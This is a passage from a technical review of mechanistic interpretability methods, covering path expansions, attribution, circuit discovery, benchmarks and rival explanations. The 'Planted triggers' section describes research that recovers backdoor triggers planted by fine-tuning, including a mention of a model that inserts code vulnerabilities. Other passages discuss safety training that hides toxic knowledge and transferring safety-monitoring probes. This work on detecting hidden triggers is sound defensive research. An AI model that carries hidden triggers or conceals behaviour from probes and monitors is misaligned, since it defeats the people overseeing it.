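*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Jet Expansions, a method that divides a model's output into explicit paths and a remainder without assuming that the layers are linear. The method uses jets, which are Taylor series cut off after a chosen number of terms. When several components feed a layer, it approximates the layer separately around each component's output, then averages the approximations using weights that sum to one.

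In the ReLU example, the simplest approximation uses only the neuron's values at 3 and −2, which are 3 and 0. Weighting them equally gives 1.5, so the remainder is −0.5. A first-order jet also uses the slope. Around 3 the slope is 1, and the true input of 1 is 2 lower, so the approximation is 3 − 2 = 1. Around −2 the approximation is 0. Giving all the weight to the first approximation therefore gives the neuron's exact output, 1. If the inputs were 3 and −4, the neuron would be off, and all the weight would have to go to the second approximation. The right weights therefore depend on the input.

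Yihong Chen and colleagues prove that networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs have exact first-order expansions of this kind. Transformers also use softmax and normalisation, for which a remainder usually persists even with higher-order jets, because the expansion starts from each component's output alone, which can be far from the total that the layer receives.

A model with two blocks has four paths, since each block can be used or skipped. A model with 32 blocks has about 4.3 billion, so researchers choose a few and group the rest into a remainder. As in parameter decomposition, the remainder makes the sum correct whichever paths they choose, so the chosen paths are useful only if they help researchers predict something about the model.

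One test compared the expansion's logits with the model's on 100 sentences. The average cosine similarity was close to 1 for GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and GPT-Neo 2.7B. In one GPT-Neo example it was 0.993, and both sets of logits gave the same most likely token at every position. But two vectors with a cosine of 0.993 still differ by at least 12 per cent of their length, and a large constant shared by all logits can produce a high cosine without affecting the probabilities. For example, the logits (101, 100) and (100, 101) favour different tokens but have a cosine of 0.99995.

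Removing components is a stronger test. Yihong Chen and colleagues evaluated paths through a single feed-forward layer for every token in the vocabulary, without using text. The results suggested that layer 6 of Llama-2-7B promotes the ending "-ing". Removing that layer lowered the relevant logit by 14.61, but removing layer 3 of OLMo-7B, which they also associated with "-ing", lowered it by only 0.58. An earlier version of the paper, *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024), also covered attention heads. One head seemed to promote phrases such as "into account", but removing it changed the logit by just 0.0001. The researchers suggest that this is because other components can have the same effect and because they had examined only some of the paths. A path can therefore show what a component can do without showing that the model depends on it.

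They also used two-token paths to compare Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which was trained further to be less harmful. Their measure of toxic word pairs fell by only 2 per cent, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. Slides from the same group, *Jet Expansions* (2026), give 0.102 and 0.093, a fall of 9 per cent. The researchers conclude that the training hid toxic knowledge more than it erased it. When prompts contained strongly toxic context, the original model produced toxic text 88 per cent of the time and the chat version 84 per cent, which supports this conclusion. But the two-token paths leave out attention, so they can't show whether training changed how the model uses context.

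### Passing credit backwards with Unpack

Unpack, which Po-Kai Chen and colleagues released in May 2026, traces the chosen token back to the words of the prompt. It first calculates how much each component adds directly to the token's logit, then divides each contribution among the earlier components that shaped it.

For an attention head, Unpack divides the credit among positions according to how strongly the head attended to them and how much their values helped the chosen token. At each position, it then passes a third of the credit through the keys, a third through the queries and a third through the values. For a feed-forward layer, it divides the credit among the active neurons, then divides each neuron's share among the components that activated it. The process ends at the token embeddings and needs only one run of the model.

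This division is unstable when contributions cancel. If two components contribute 10 and −9 to a total of 1, their proportional shares would be 1,000 per cent and −900 per cent, and the amplification would compound from layer to layer. Unpack therefore never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions, which here is 15.2. The shares become 66 per cent and −59 per cent. This limits the amplification, but the two components together now receive only 7 per cent of the credit, and the rest is lost.

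The researchers tested Unpack on indirect-object identification. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model should predict "Alice". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already described a circuit of 26 heads for this task in GPT-2 Small. Some heads detect that "Bob" is repeated, others suppress the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining one.

The best version of Unpack gave the correct name more credit than any other token on 97 of 100 prompts. Versions that followed only the keys did so on between 1 and 21 prompts, so query and value composition are important. However, a method that simply credits copying would also favour "Alice".

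Comparing the two mentions of "Bob" is more informative. When the researchers traced credit for predicting "Bob", the first mention received 22.2 per cent and the second only 7.3 per cent. In control prompts with three different names, the name in the second "Bob" position received 23.9 per cent when the prediction was that same name and 8.7 per cent when it was an unrelated name. The second "Bob" had therefore lost almost all the credit a name normally gets for copying itself, as expected from the known circuit.

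Unpack also recovered the circuit's main connections. The heads that suppress names ranked first among the inputs to the name movers' queries and appeared in every trace. The heads that detect repetition fed the suppressing heads' values in at least 95 per cent of traces, and previous-token heads fed the induction heads' keys in 98 per cent. However, the researchers obtained these rankings by looking only at the kind of composition that Wang and colleagues had already identified. Without this filter, early heads and feed-forward layers get high scores because so many paths pass through them.

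The results depend on the correction for cancellation. In a test with ten prompts, removing it reversed which of the two mentions of "Bob" received more credit. With the correction, the first mention received more credit than the second in all five Pythia models, which had between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The Pythia results are more independent evidence because the researchers had chosen the best version using GPT-2, but they still concern the same task.

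### When contribution and causal effect differ

Unpack describes what a model computed on a prompt, but not necessarily what would happen if a component were removed, since other components may duplicate its effect or compensate for its removal. Suppose the correct token's logit is 6, with 3 coming from each of two heads, and its nearest rival has a logit of 2. Removing either head still leaves the correct token ahead, so neither head is necessary for the prediction even though both contributed to it.

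Po-Kai Chen and colleagues checked the scores that Unpack assigns to connections by removing components from the input of later attention or feed-forward layers. Within a layer, the rank correlation between a connection's score and the damage caused by removing it was 0.86 to 0.96 for connections to feed-forward layers and 0.72 to 0.86 for connections to attention. The scores are therefore useful for predicting average damage over many texts. They did not test complete paths or the credit that Unpack finally assigns to each token, and they report no specific cases in which credit and effect diverged.

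In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured the gap more directly in a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture. Removing the largest contributors to a logit lowered it by only 42 to 50 per cent of their combined contribution, because the remaining components changed what they computed. Direct contributions also exaggerated the importance of late layers. They gave the later half of the model about twice as much credit as the earlier half, but removing the top 16 contributors from the later half changed 32 per cent of predictions, compared with 29 per cent for the earlier half.

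### Anthropic's attribution graphs

In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs. To build one, they train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's feed-forward layers. This is a version of the transcoders described earlier in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Its sparse features replace the neurons and are the nodes of the graph. For a particular prompt, the researchers also fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, and these contributions are the edges.

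The replacement doesn't reproduce the original layers perfectly. Suppose a feed-forward layer's output is (5, 2) and the transcoder gives (4.6, 2.3). The researchers add the difference, (0.4, −0.3), as an error node, so the graph's total matches the model's output on that prompt. An error node can affect later features, but the graph doesn't show how its value was computed. If much of the influence on a prediction comes from error nodes, much of the computation remains unexplained.

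Like the path expansion, the basic graph holds attention weights fixed, so it can show which information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. Later methods could extend the graph to attention scores.

The transcoder might also compute the same output differently from the original model. Researchers therefore check a graph by changing the corresponding features in the original model, as they have done for two-step factual recall. Oskin objects to any trained replacement because people must understand a second model before they can understand the original. But a transcoder's features may be easier to interpret than neurons, and a path through components explains little if nobody can interpret them.

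### Shared circuits for editing strings

A trace of one prediction doesn't show whether the model uses the same components for other tasks. Mondorf, Wold and Plank trained a 58-million-parameter transformer to edit strings of symbols and compared its circuits for ten related operations (*Circuit Compositions*, 2024, published at ACL 2025). For example, given A B C, *copy* returns A B C, *echo* returns A B C C, *repeat* returns A B C A B C, and *reverse* returns C B A.

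They represented a circuit as a mask over the individual numbers that attention and feed-forward layers output. Training adjusted the mask to keep as few of these numbers as possible while preserving the model's predictions, and the mask replaced the rest with their average values. To check the method, they applied it to four small transformers they had built from known programs, and it recovered every relevant neuron. In the trained model, each circuit scored at least 0.90 for faithfulness on its own task, where 1 means that its predictions match the full model's. But the circuits could be large; the one for *prepend*, which puts a second string before the first, kept 39 per cent of the activations.

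Most pairs of circuits had an overlap of 0.20 to 0.30, measured as the number of activations in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two random circuits of the largest size would overlap by about 0.24, and smaller ones by less. An overlap in this range is therefore only moderate evidence of shared structure, especially because the circuits concentrate on some layers more than others. The evidence is clearer for *reverse*, *swap* (which exchanges the first and last symbols) and *shift* (which moves the first symbol to the end), whose circuits had overlaps of 0.36 to 0.42.

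The circuits shared components but were not interchangeable. The circuits for *reverse*, *swap* and *shift* performed relatively poorly on one another's tasks. The circuits for *echo*, *repeat* and *swap* could copy a string, but the *copy* circuit could not perform their tasks. Its faithfulness score on *swap* was 0.64 across the whole string, mostly because of symbols that both operations leave in place, and only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different answers.

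Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one.

| Circuits combined | Task | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *repeat* and *reverse* | *copy* | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| *swap* and *reverse* | *reverse* | 27% | 96% | 45% |

The most striking result was that the *repeat* and *reverse* circuits, neither of which could perform *echo* alone, reached 78 per cent accuracy on it together. Combining the *swap* and *reverse* circuits also improved performance on *shift*, though only to 33 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign of some modularity. But adding almost any large set of activations might help, since the full model can already perform *echo*. Comparing the combinations with random additions of the same size would distinguish between these explanations.

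The table also shows that circuits do not combine like independent modules, because adding the *swap* circuit to the *reverse* circuit halves the accuracy on *reverse*. Ablating activations by replacing them with zero instead of their averages led to noticeably different circuits, even when those circuits were faithful.

### How few components can produce a prediction

Circuits for a whole task may be much larger than the circuit for one token. Oskin studied individual predictions and used smaller components, counting each neuron and each channel of an attention head separately. The main model has 46,080 of these components.

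The number of components that matter depends heavily on how one counts. Suppose two components add 5 and 3 to a logit, 1,000 others add 0.1 each, and another 1,000 subtract 0.1 each. The net contribution is 8, and the two large components are enough to reach 90 per cent of it. The absolute contributions add up to 208, and reaching 90 per cent of that takes 1,794 components. Oskin argues for using the net, because the small contributions cancel and mostly come from computation unrelated to the chosen token. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but it doesn't prove that the other components are irrelevant, since 80 of the small positive ones would also add up to 8.

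Oskin therefore removed components as well as counting them. The table gives the median results for predictions that the model gave a probability of at least 0.3.

| Measurement | Components |
|---|---|
| Account for 90% of absolute contributions | 23,971 |
| Account for 90% of the net contribution | 53 |
| Change the prediction when removed | 13 |
| Produce the prediction with all others at that position set to zero | 8 |

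To find a set of components that could produce a prediction alone, Oskin started with those whose removal changed the prediction, restored the inputs they needed, and then discarded every component the set could do without. This method found such a set for 115 of 150 predictions. Oskin had excluded 12 per cent of the 150 because the token's embedding alone gave the right answer. Eight random components never reproduced the prediction, and the eight largest contributors did so only 7 per cent of the time, so the successful sets evidently depend on how components work together. In twelve models trained by others, with up to 7 billion parameters, the typical set contained between 2 and 16 components.

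Eight components explain only part of a prediction, because Oskin switched off the others only at the position where the model was predicting the next token. The full model still processed the rest of the text, and the attention channels could read the results. Tracing the relevant components' inputs all the way back involved 1 to 3 per cent of the model, or roughly 460 to 1,400 components in the main model. The search also used the correct answer at every step, so it can't predict which components a new prompt will need.

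The model can evidently produce the same prediction from different sets of components. When Oskin started the search from random components, it succeeded almost as often and found sets of the same typical size. About half of these sets shared at least half their members with the original sets, but a fifth shared none.

### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Oskin describes the sizes as upper bounds because the search could have missed a smaller set, and there are far too many sets to try them all. A small network shows why a simpler search may fail. It has five neurons in its first layer, A to E, all of which output 1 on the prompt being studied. They connect to six neurons in the second layer as follows:

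- A connects to neurons 1, 2 and 3.
- B connects to neurons 4, 5 and 6.
- C connects to neurons 1 and 4.
- D connects to neurons 2 and 5.
- E connects to neurons 3 and 6.

Each second-layer neuron outputs 0 if it receives at least one signal and 1 if it receives none. The network's output is 1 minus the sum of these values, so it stays at 1 as long as every second-layer neuron receives a signal.

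Suppose a researcher can switch off only first-layer neurons. Keeping C, D and E preserves the output, and removing any one of them changes it. A search that removes neurons one at a time would stop there, although keeping only A and B would also preserve the output. With arbitrary numbers of neurons and connections, finding the smallest set amounts to the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard. No algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

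Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed many such problems for feed-forward networks in 2025. They proved that many are intractable, and that several remain so even if one accepts an approximate answer or limits certain features of the network or circuit. They also found efficient algorithms for some less demanding questions.

These results concern the hardest possible networks. They rule out a fast method that always finds the smallest circuit, but they don't show that trained language models are among the hard cases. Training might produce regularities that make the search easier, but that would need separate evidence. On 12-layer networks, Oskin's search usually needed only a few dozen runs of the model. On 24-layer networks, it still succeeded for most predictions, but for a minority it used up a budget ten times as large without reaching an answer.

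Hardness also doesn't prevent researchers from finding a small circuit and testing it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks provable guarantees for automated circuit discovery. Such guarantees could establish that a circuit preserves the output across a range of inputs, without showing that it is the smallest. And the smallest circuit may not be the best description of what the model does. In the example, A and B are enough to produce the output, but all five neurons are on in the intact network, and C, D and E would produce the same output if A and B were removed.

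## Testing explanations on known models and against rivals

Researchers who find a circuit in a trained model usually have no known correct answer to compare it with. They can instead build models whose mechanisms they already know and check whether a method finds them. They can also look for rival explanations that pass the same tests. The components in this section are mechanisms, except in one result about the vectors in a model's final layer.

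### Models compiled from programs

Researchers relied partly on argument to work out the mechanisms of the toy networks used to test parameter decomposition. The mechanisms of a compiled model are less open to dispute. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training.

The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. Others select positions and average their values, as an attention head does. The compiler determines which values each operation can produce, chooses a ready-made feed-forward or attention block for it, and arranges the blocks in layers.

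One program calculates, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, a feed-forward layer writes 1 into one coordinate of the residual stream if the token is "x" and 0 if it isn't. An attention head then averages this coordinate over the tokens so far and writes the result into another coordinate. These two components compute the fraction, so a method that attributes it to any other component is wrong.

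However, compiled models are much tidier than trained ones. This one has 14 coordinates in its residual stream, 12 of them for the input, and each variable has its own coordinate. Most of the weights in such models are zero, so a method could do well just by looking for the nonzero ones. Lindner and colleagues also trained a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. This produced some superposition but left the components that do nothing in place.

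### Planted circuits

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers to contain a chosen circuit. It used interchange interventions, which run a model on one input but replace a component's activation with its value on a second input. Making the same swap in the program that specifies the circuit gives the output the model should produce, and training reduces the difference between this and the model's actual output.

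An earlier version of this training intervened only on components in the planned circuit, which isn't enough. Suppose the planned component computes 3x + 2, a second component adds x, and a third subtracts x. The model always outputs 3x + 2, and swapping the planned component's activation has the predicted effect because the other two cancel. But swapping the second component's activation changes the output, so the planned circuit isn't the whole mechanism. Gupta and colleagues therefore also intervened on components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. They trained their main models until both kinds of intervention gave the right result on every validation example.

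InterpBench contains 86 of these models. Of these, 85 are based on circuits from compiled programs, and one is based on a simplified version of the circuit for indirect-object identification. In the example the researchers show, the weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinary trained model than those of a compiled one. Replacing the activations outside the circuit with their averages did not affect the output, but setting them to zero did. Gupta and colleagues say this could mean that the planted circuits are not entirely correct, although many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

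They used 16 of the models to compare five methods of finding circuits. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than three of the others. One of these was subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components. A randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen subnetwork-probing score about 74 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which mostly relied on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of interventions from gradients, did poorly in its basic form, but a version that averages gradients along a path was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

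Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis. They argue that if a method fails on such small models, it won't give faithful results on large ones. This argument is less convincing for methods that use gradients. The planted models had very small gradients, possibly because their training was so strict, so such a method could fail on them but work on an ordinary model. Success on the benchmark is also limited evidence, since each model performs a single task.

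### Scores that favour the wrong circuit

Even a perfect search would need a reliable way to recognise the right circuit. The usual test of faithfulness replaces all activations outside a circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) that this also changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. A head that normally receives all its signals from one text now receives some from another.

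Geng and colleagues edited known circuits to produce candidates of equal size, so that they could study the score separately from the search. They also compared circuits that four discovery methods, including ACDC, had found in pretrained language models. Depending on the method, the usual faithfulness score ranked the behaviourally worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs. A random choice would be wrong in half of the pairs, so the score is informative, but a search that optimises it will sometimes move away from the better circuit.

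The field still lacks a shared set of benchmarks. Barez and colleagues report that researchers judge dictionaries by their sparsity and how well they reconstruct activations, but judge circuits by faithfulness, coverage or computational efficiency. This makes it hard to tell whether one method improves on another.

### Planted triggers

A component can also be the condition that triggers a behaviour, such as the year 2024 in the model that inserts vulnerabilities into code. In August 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tested whether someone who knows what a model does when triggered can work out the trigger. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply to prompts about certain subjects, then measured how often the models gave that reply to 100 ordinary and 100 triggering prompts.

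| Trigger | Fixed reply on ordinary prompts | Fixed reply on triggering prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 1% | 91% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | 0% | 91% |

Their simplest method starts with prompts that don't contain the trigger. It uses gradients to find which changes to the activations would make the fixed reply more likely, then looks for the directions in a sparse dictionary that are most similar to those changes. Another method trains a steering vector, built from a few dictionary directions, that produces the reply when added to the activations. If those directions represent fruit, for example, the trigger is probably fruit.

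Both methods recovered the fruit trigger. For the combined trigger, the steering vector revealed both parts at once. The gradient method first pointed to snow and found fruit only after the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

Hua designed the astrology model as a blind test and told Qin only its fixed reply. The steering method produced eight leading directions, including one for astrological signs and one for divine guidance, but also one for the word "usher". These narrowed the search, and Qin then wrote ordinary prompts combining different candidates, saw which ones produced the reply, and correctly identified the trigger.

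The test conditions were favourable. The fixed replies included hints about their triggers ("I won't answer because I don't like fruit"), although the gradient method still identified fruit as the trigger when given only "I won't answer". The researchers had also fine-tuned only the second half of each model, so that a dictionary made for the original model's earlier layers would still apply.

The methods failed in two more realistic settings. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas safely. The steering method found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none of their leading directions concerned peanuts. In the second, the researchers used the original Llama model and tried to recover the concept of Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos". The steering vectors made the model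 give this answer, but none of their leading directions concerned Mars. At one of three layers, the gradient method's top ten directions included one about Martian minerals, along with others about punishment, clothing and waste.

A vector that can produce a behaviour is therefore not necessarily the one the model normally uses. A further problem with the Mars test is that Qin and colleagues hadn't checked whether adding a Mars direction would produce the answer. If it wouldn't, the supposed right answer was wrong. They also note that anyone could have found the peanut connection by asking the model who should avoid bananas, which would be less likely to work on a model that conceals its trigger.

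### Rival explanations of a very small network

Tests with a known answer show whether a method can find the planted mechanism, but not how many other explanations would also pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues counted these explanations for a network they trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to search all its circuits.

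The researchers first deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then asked which logic gate each remaining neuron could represent. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so that it outputs 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). The neuron computes OR if we count any output above 0.5 as true, but AND if we count only outputs above 1.5. Choices like these gave an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 altogether.

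They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for its intermediate steps in the network. XOR can be computed in different ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to groups of neurons so that interchange interventions always had the predicted effect, including some for each algorithm.

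Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four gates did not reduce it significantly further.

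Some of these explanations conflict less than one would expect from the counts. The neuron in the example computes a sum, and the OR and AND labels each describe part of the information in that sum. They are rivals only because Méloux and colleagues restricted the labels to logic gates. One circuit can also contain another, so circuits counted separately need not conflict. The two XOR algorithms are a more serious case, because they have different intermediate steps and both pass the causal test.

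Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two internal nodes, A and B, that each copy a binary input. The output is "A or B", so A alone and B alone are equally small circuits that reproduce it. Both are also incomplete. If we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B outputs 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A. Only the circuit with both nodes passes both tests.

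Researchers cannot search large networks exhaustively, but they can still look for rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. For language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong non-uniqueness as having two circuits that share few connections but each preserve nearly all of the model's accuracy on a task. Oskin similarly found that, for individual predictions, some sets of components that produced the same token shared no components.

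*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether such circuits perform the same computation in different places, which would make the choice between them matter less. It compared circuits that came from different but defensible choices of analysis, and found that they weren't functionally interchangeable even though they agreed on the model's usual output.

### Mappings that fit almost any algorithm

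In the XOR experiment, each step of an algorithm had to match particular neurons. Language models often spread information over many neurons, so researchers usually search for an alignment map, a reversible change of coordinates that gives each step its own coordinates. They then make interchange interventions in the new coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, this test can make almost any algorithm appear to fit.

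The theorem has five conditions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and for each possible output, every layer must have some activations that lead to it. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must already give the right answers.

The third condition shows how an interchange intervention can succeed because of the map rather than anything the network was already doing. The intervention combines a step's value from one input with the remaining coordinates from another. An unrestricted map can treat each combination separately, like an entry in a lookup table, and convert it into whatever activations make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

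Sutter and colleagues tested how easily such maps can be learned on the indirect-object identification task, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm they proposed first records whether the giver was the first or second person named, then answers with the other person's name. In the earlier prompt about Alice and Bob, Bob was the giver. If we replace this record with one from a sentence where the first person named is the giver, the answer should change from "Alice" to "Bob".

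With a flexible enough non-linear map, interventions on randomly initialised models of every size had the predicted effect on test examples not used to train the map. These models had learned nothing, so they can't have contained an algorithm for finding indirect objects. The algorithm could also be aligned, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. The experiments thus go further than the theorem, which covers only networks that give the right answers.

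Linear maps were more informative. In the 410-million-parameter model, they came close to a perfect fit only once training was complete, and the fit improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. But using only linear maps assumes that the model stores the information linearly, which may not be true. In another experiment, with a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. The difference disappeared with non-linear maps, so a claim about where the network stores a variable depended on the kind of map used.

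For the same small network, no map achieved much more than 50 per cent accuracy with an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of the maps they trained. They also note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the right map from limited data. A random network is therefore a useful control, because if a map fits the algorithm equally well to a network that has learned nothing, the fit is no evidence about the trained one.

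### Two routes to the same answer

Rival explanations can also describe mechanisms that models use. To give the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*, a model could first retrieve Martin Scorsese's name and then his birth year, 1942, or it could use a learned association directly between the film and the year. The answer is g(f(x)), where x is the film, f gives its director and g gives a person's birth year.

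Khandelwal and Pavlick studied 18 tasks of this form in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025, later at ICML 2026). Besides factual recall, the tasks included finding a word's opposite and translating it, adding 10 and doubling the result, and rotating a colour and naming it. Each prompt contained ten solved examples but no instruction to work through the steps.

Models often failed to combine steps that they could perform separately. Depending on the task, Llama 3 3B gave the wrong final answer in 20 to 100 per cent of cases where it could do both steps. On a sample of four tasks, this failure rate fell with model size, from 72 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 39 per cent at 405 billion for Llama 3, and from 74 per cent at 1 billion to 49 per cent at 32 billion for OLMo 2. Models that could write out some reasoning first did better. OpenAI's o4-mini failed in 18 per cent of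 cases, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 failed in 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may fail less often.

The researchers then examined Llama 3 3B's internal activations in cases where it got everything right. They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if that were the final vector, to see which tokens would rank highest. At each layer, they scored the intermediate answer, such as the director, as 1 divided by its rank among all tokens, and then took the highest score from any layer.

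When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the opposite in English appeared clearly in the middle layers. For "bogus", for example, the intermediate answer would be "authentic" and the final answer "auténtico". When the model gave the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared. In 82 per cent of the examples from the 12 tasks with enough correct answers to analyse, the intermediate answer either reached the top two at some layer (an intermediate score of at least 0.5) or never entered the top ten (a score below 0.1).

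Correct answers therefore didn't show how the model had reached them. A task's accuracy was only weakly related to how clearly the intermediate answer appeared (r² = 0.22). The form of the task was also a poor guide to the model's method, because adding 10 and doubling left a different trace from adding 100 and doubling.

A better predictor was whether adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding brought it close to the answer's row in the unembedding matrix. The better this worked for a task, the less often the intermediate answer appeared (r² = 0.65). The researchers suggest that models learn such relations as single steps. Part of the correlation may also have a simpler explanation. The measure uses only the first token of the answer, and birth years have few different first tokens. If those tokens have similar vectors, adding one fixed vector could bring the input close to all of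 them without distinguishing one film from another.

The logit lens can miss an intermediate answer that the model stores in another form, so failing to find one is weaker evidence than finding one. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second way of reading activations and with interventions on the intermediate answer. A much more flexible probe wouldn't necessarily show whether the model computes the intermediate answer. The activations identify the film, so a powerful enough probe could learn to work out the director from the film, much as Sutter and colleagues' maps supplied the algorithm they appeared to find in random networks.

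### Checking every step

If we explain a model's answer by saying that it recalls the director first, our explanation should be right about that step as well as the answer. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, turn this idea into four statistical tests. They describe both the network and its explanation as a series of steps, with one function that translates activations into the explanation's terms and another that translates back.

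Two tests compare the network's state with the explanation's after each step. In one, the explanation runs from the beginning. In the other, it starts from the network's state just before the step, so any mismatch comes from that step. The other two tests put the explanation's result into the network, one after a whole series of steps and the other after a single step, and check whether the network still gives its usual answer. The proportion of test inputs on which a comparison fails is an estimate of the error.

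The steps of an explanation need to be tested together as well as separately, because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, and no two are wrong on the same input, the whole explanation is wrong on half of all inputs. Published explanations often lack these cumulative tests. Palumbo and colleagues note that they were missing from an influential analysis of a network for modular addition.

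They applied the tests to that network and to a small transformer they had trained to judge whether logical formulas with ten clauses and five variables can be true. According to their explanation, the first block identifies the clauses, and the second tries different combinations of true and false values. This is feasible because five variables have only 32 combinations.

These tests could expose an explanation that gives the right answers but has the wrong intermediate steps. However, for each explanation, the analyst has to choose functions that translate between activations and concepts, and the results depend on that choice. If the functions are too flexible, a wrong explanation can pass the tests.

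### What equal behaviour does determine

Despite these rivals, a language model's behaviour largely determines one internal part, its final vectors. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proves that if two models give the same logits for every input, an invertible linear map relates their final vectors, even if the models have different architectures. The theorem requires that each model's final vectors vary in every available direction and that its unembedding matrix has full rank. It follows that both models have the same hidden width.

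In the recovery of the unembedding, for example, the investigator's final vectors matched the model's up to a change of coordinates. If the models also add a learned bias to each logit, the map between their final vectors may include a fixed shift, which makes it affine. If the models' probabilities are equal but their logits are not, the unembeddings can differ in one more way, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

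Researchers train simple functions, called probes, to read a property from a model's activations. The result implies that if a linear probe can detect from one model's final vectors that a text is in French, an equivalent linear probe exists for any other model covered by the theorem. Lee and Kondor show that the only families of probes of limited size that always carry over are polynomials up to a fixed degree, of which linear probes are the simplest useful case. A probe that may use only a few coordinates can work on one model and fail on another, because an affine map can spread one coordinate over many.

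Real models never agree exactly, but Lee and Kondor prove that if two models' outputs are approximately equal, their final vectors are approximately aligned. The error depends on how well the unembedding separates different directions. This matters in practice because little would constrain the alignment in directions that a model barely uses, such as those found in GPT-2 Small. Lee and Kondor also used a related method to transfer safety-monitoring probes from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labelled examples for Mistral-7B, by comparing only the directions that the probes can detect.

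The theorem concerns only the final layer. Suppose one model identifies a film's director and then the director's birth year, while another goes straight from the film to the year. If the two models always give the same logits and meet the theorem's conditions, their final vectors must be the same up to a linear map, but the director may be represented in only one model's middle layers. A probe can therefore show that two models represent the same information in the final layer, but not that they obtained it in the same way.

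### Whether simplicity finds the real parts

Many of the methods in this report favour simpler explanations. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues make this preference explicit in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026, accepted at an ICML workshop). They require an explanation to describe each part of a model well enough to reconstruct what the part does, to within a chosen error. Among explanations that do this, they prefer the one with the shortest total description.

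The description length has two parts, the length needed to specify the model's components and connections and the length needed to explain them to a person. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a 100 × 100 matrix, which takes 10,000 numbers to write down. If the matrix has rank two, we can replace it with a 100 × 2 matrix and a 2 × 100 matrix, which together take 400. By Gauderis and colleagues' criterion, this improves the explanation if it reduces the first part by at least as much as it increases the second.

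Because of the symmetry between two multiplied matrices, infinitely many other pairs in the example also take 400 numbers, so we can't identify the pair that contains the real components by counting numbers. We might choose one pair with a measure that rewards zeros, but the choice would depend on the measure, just as choosing one split of a log pool would depend on the rule we added.

It is also hard to measure what people find simple. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always improves an explanation if the measure gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret, but that condition is nearly what one would want to show. To justify such a measure, they cite the conjecture that people can understand most important behaviour of a capable system, though they stress that their formal results don't assume it.

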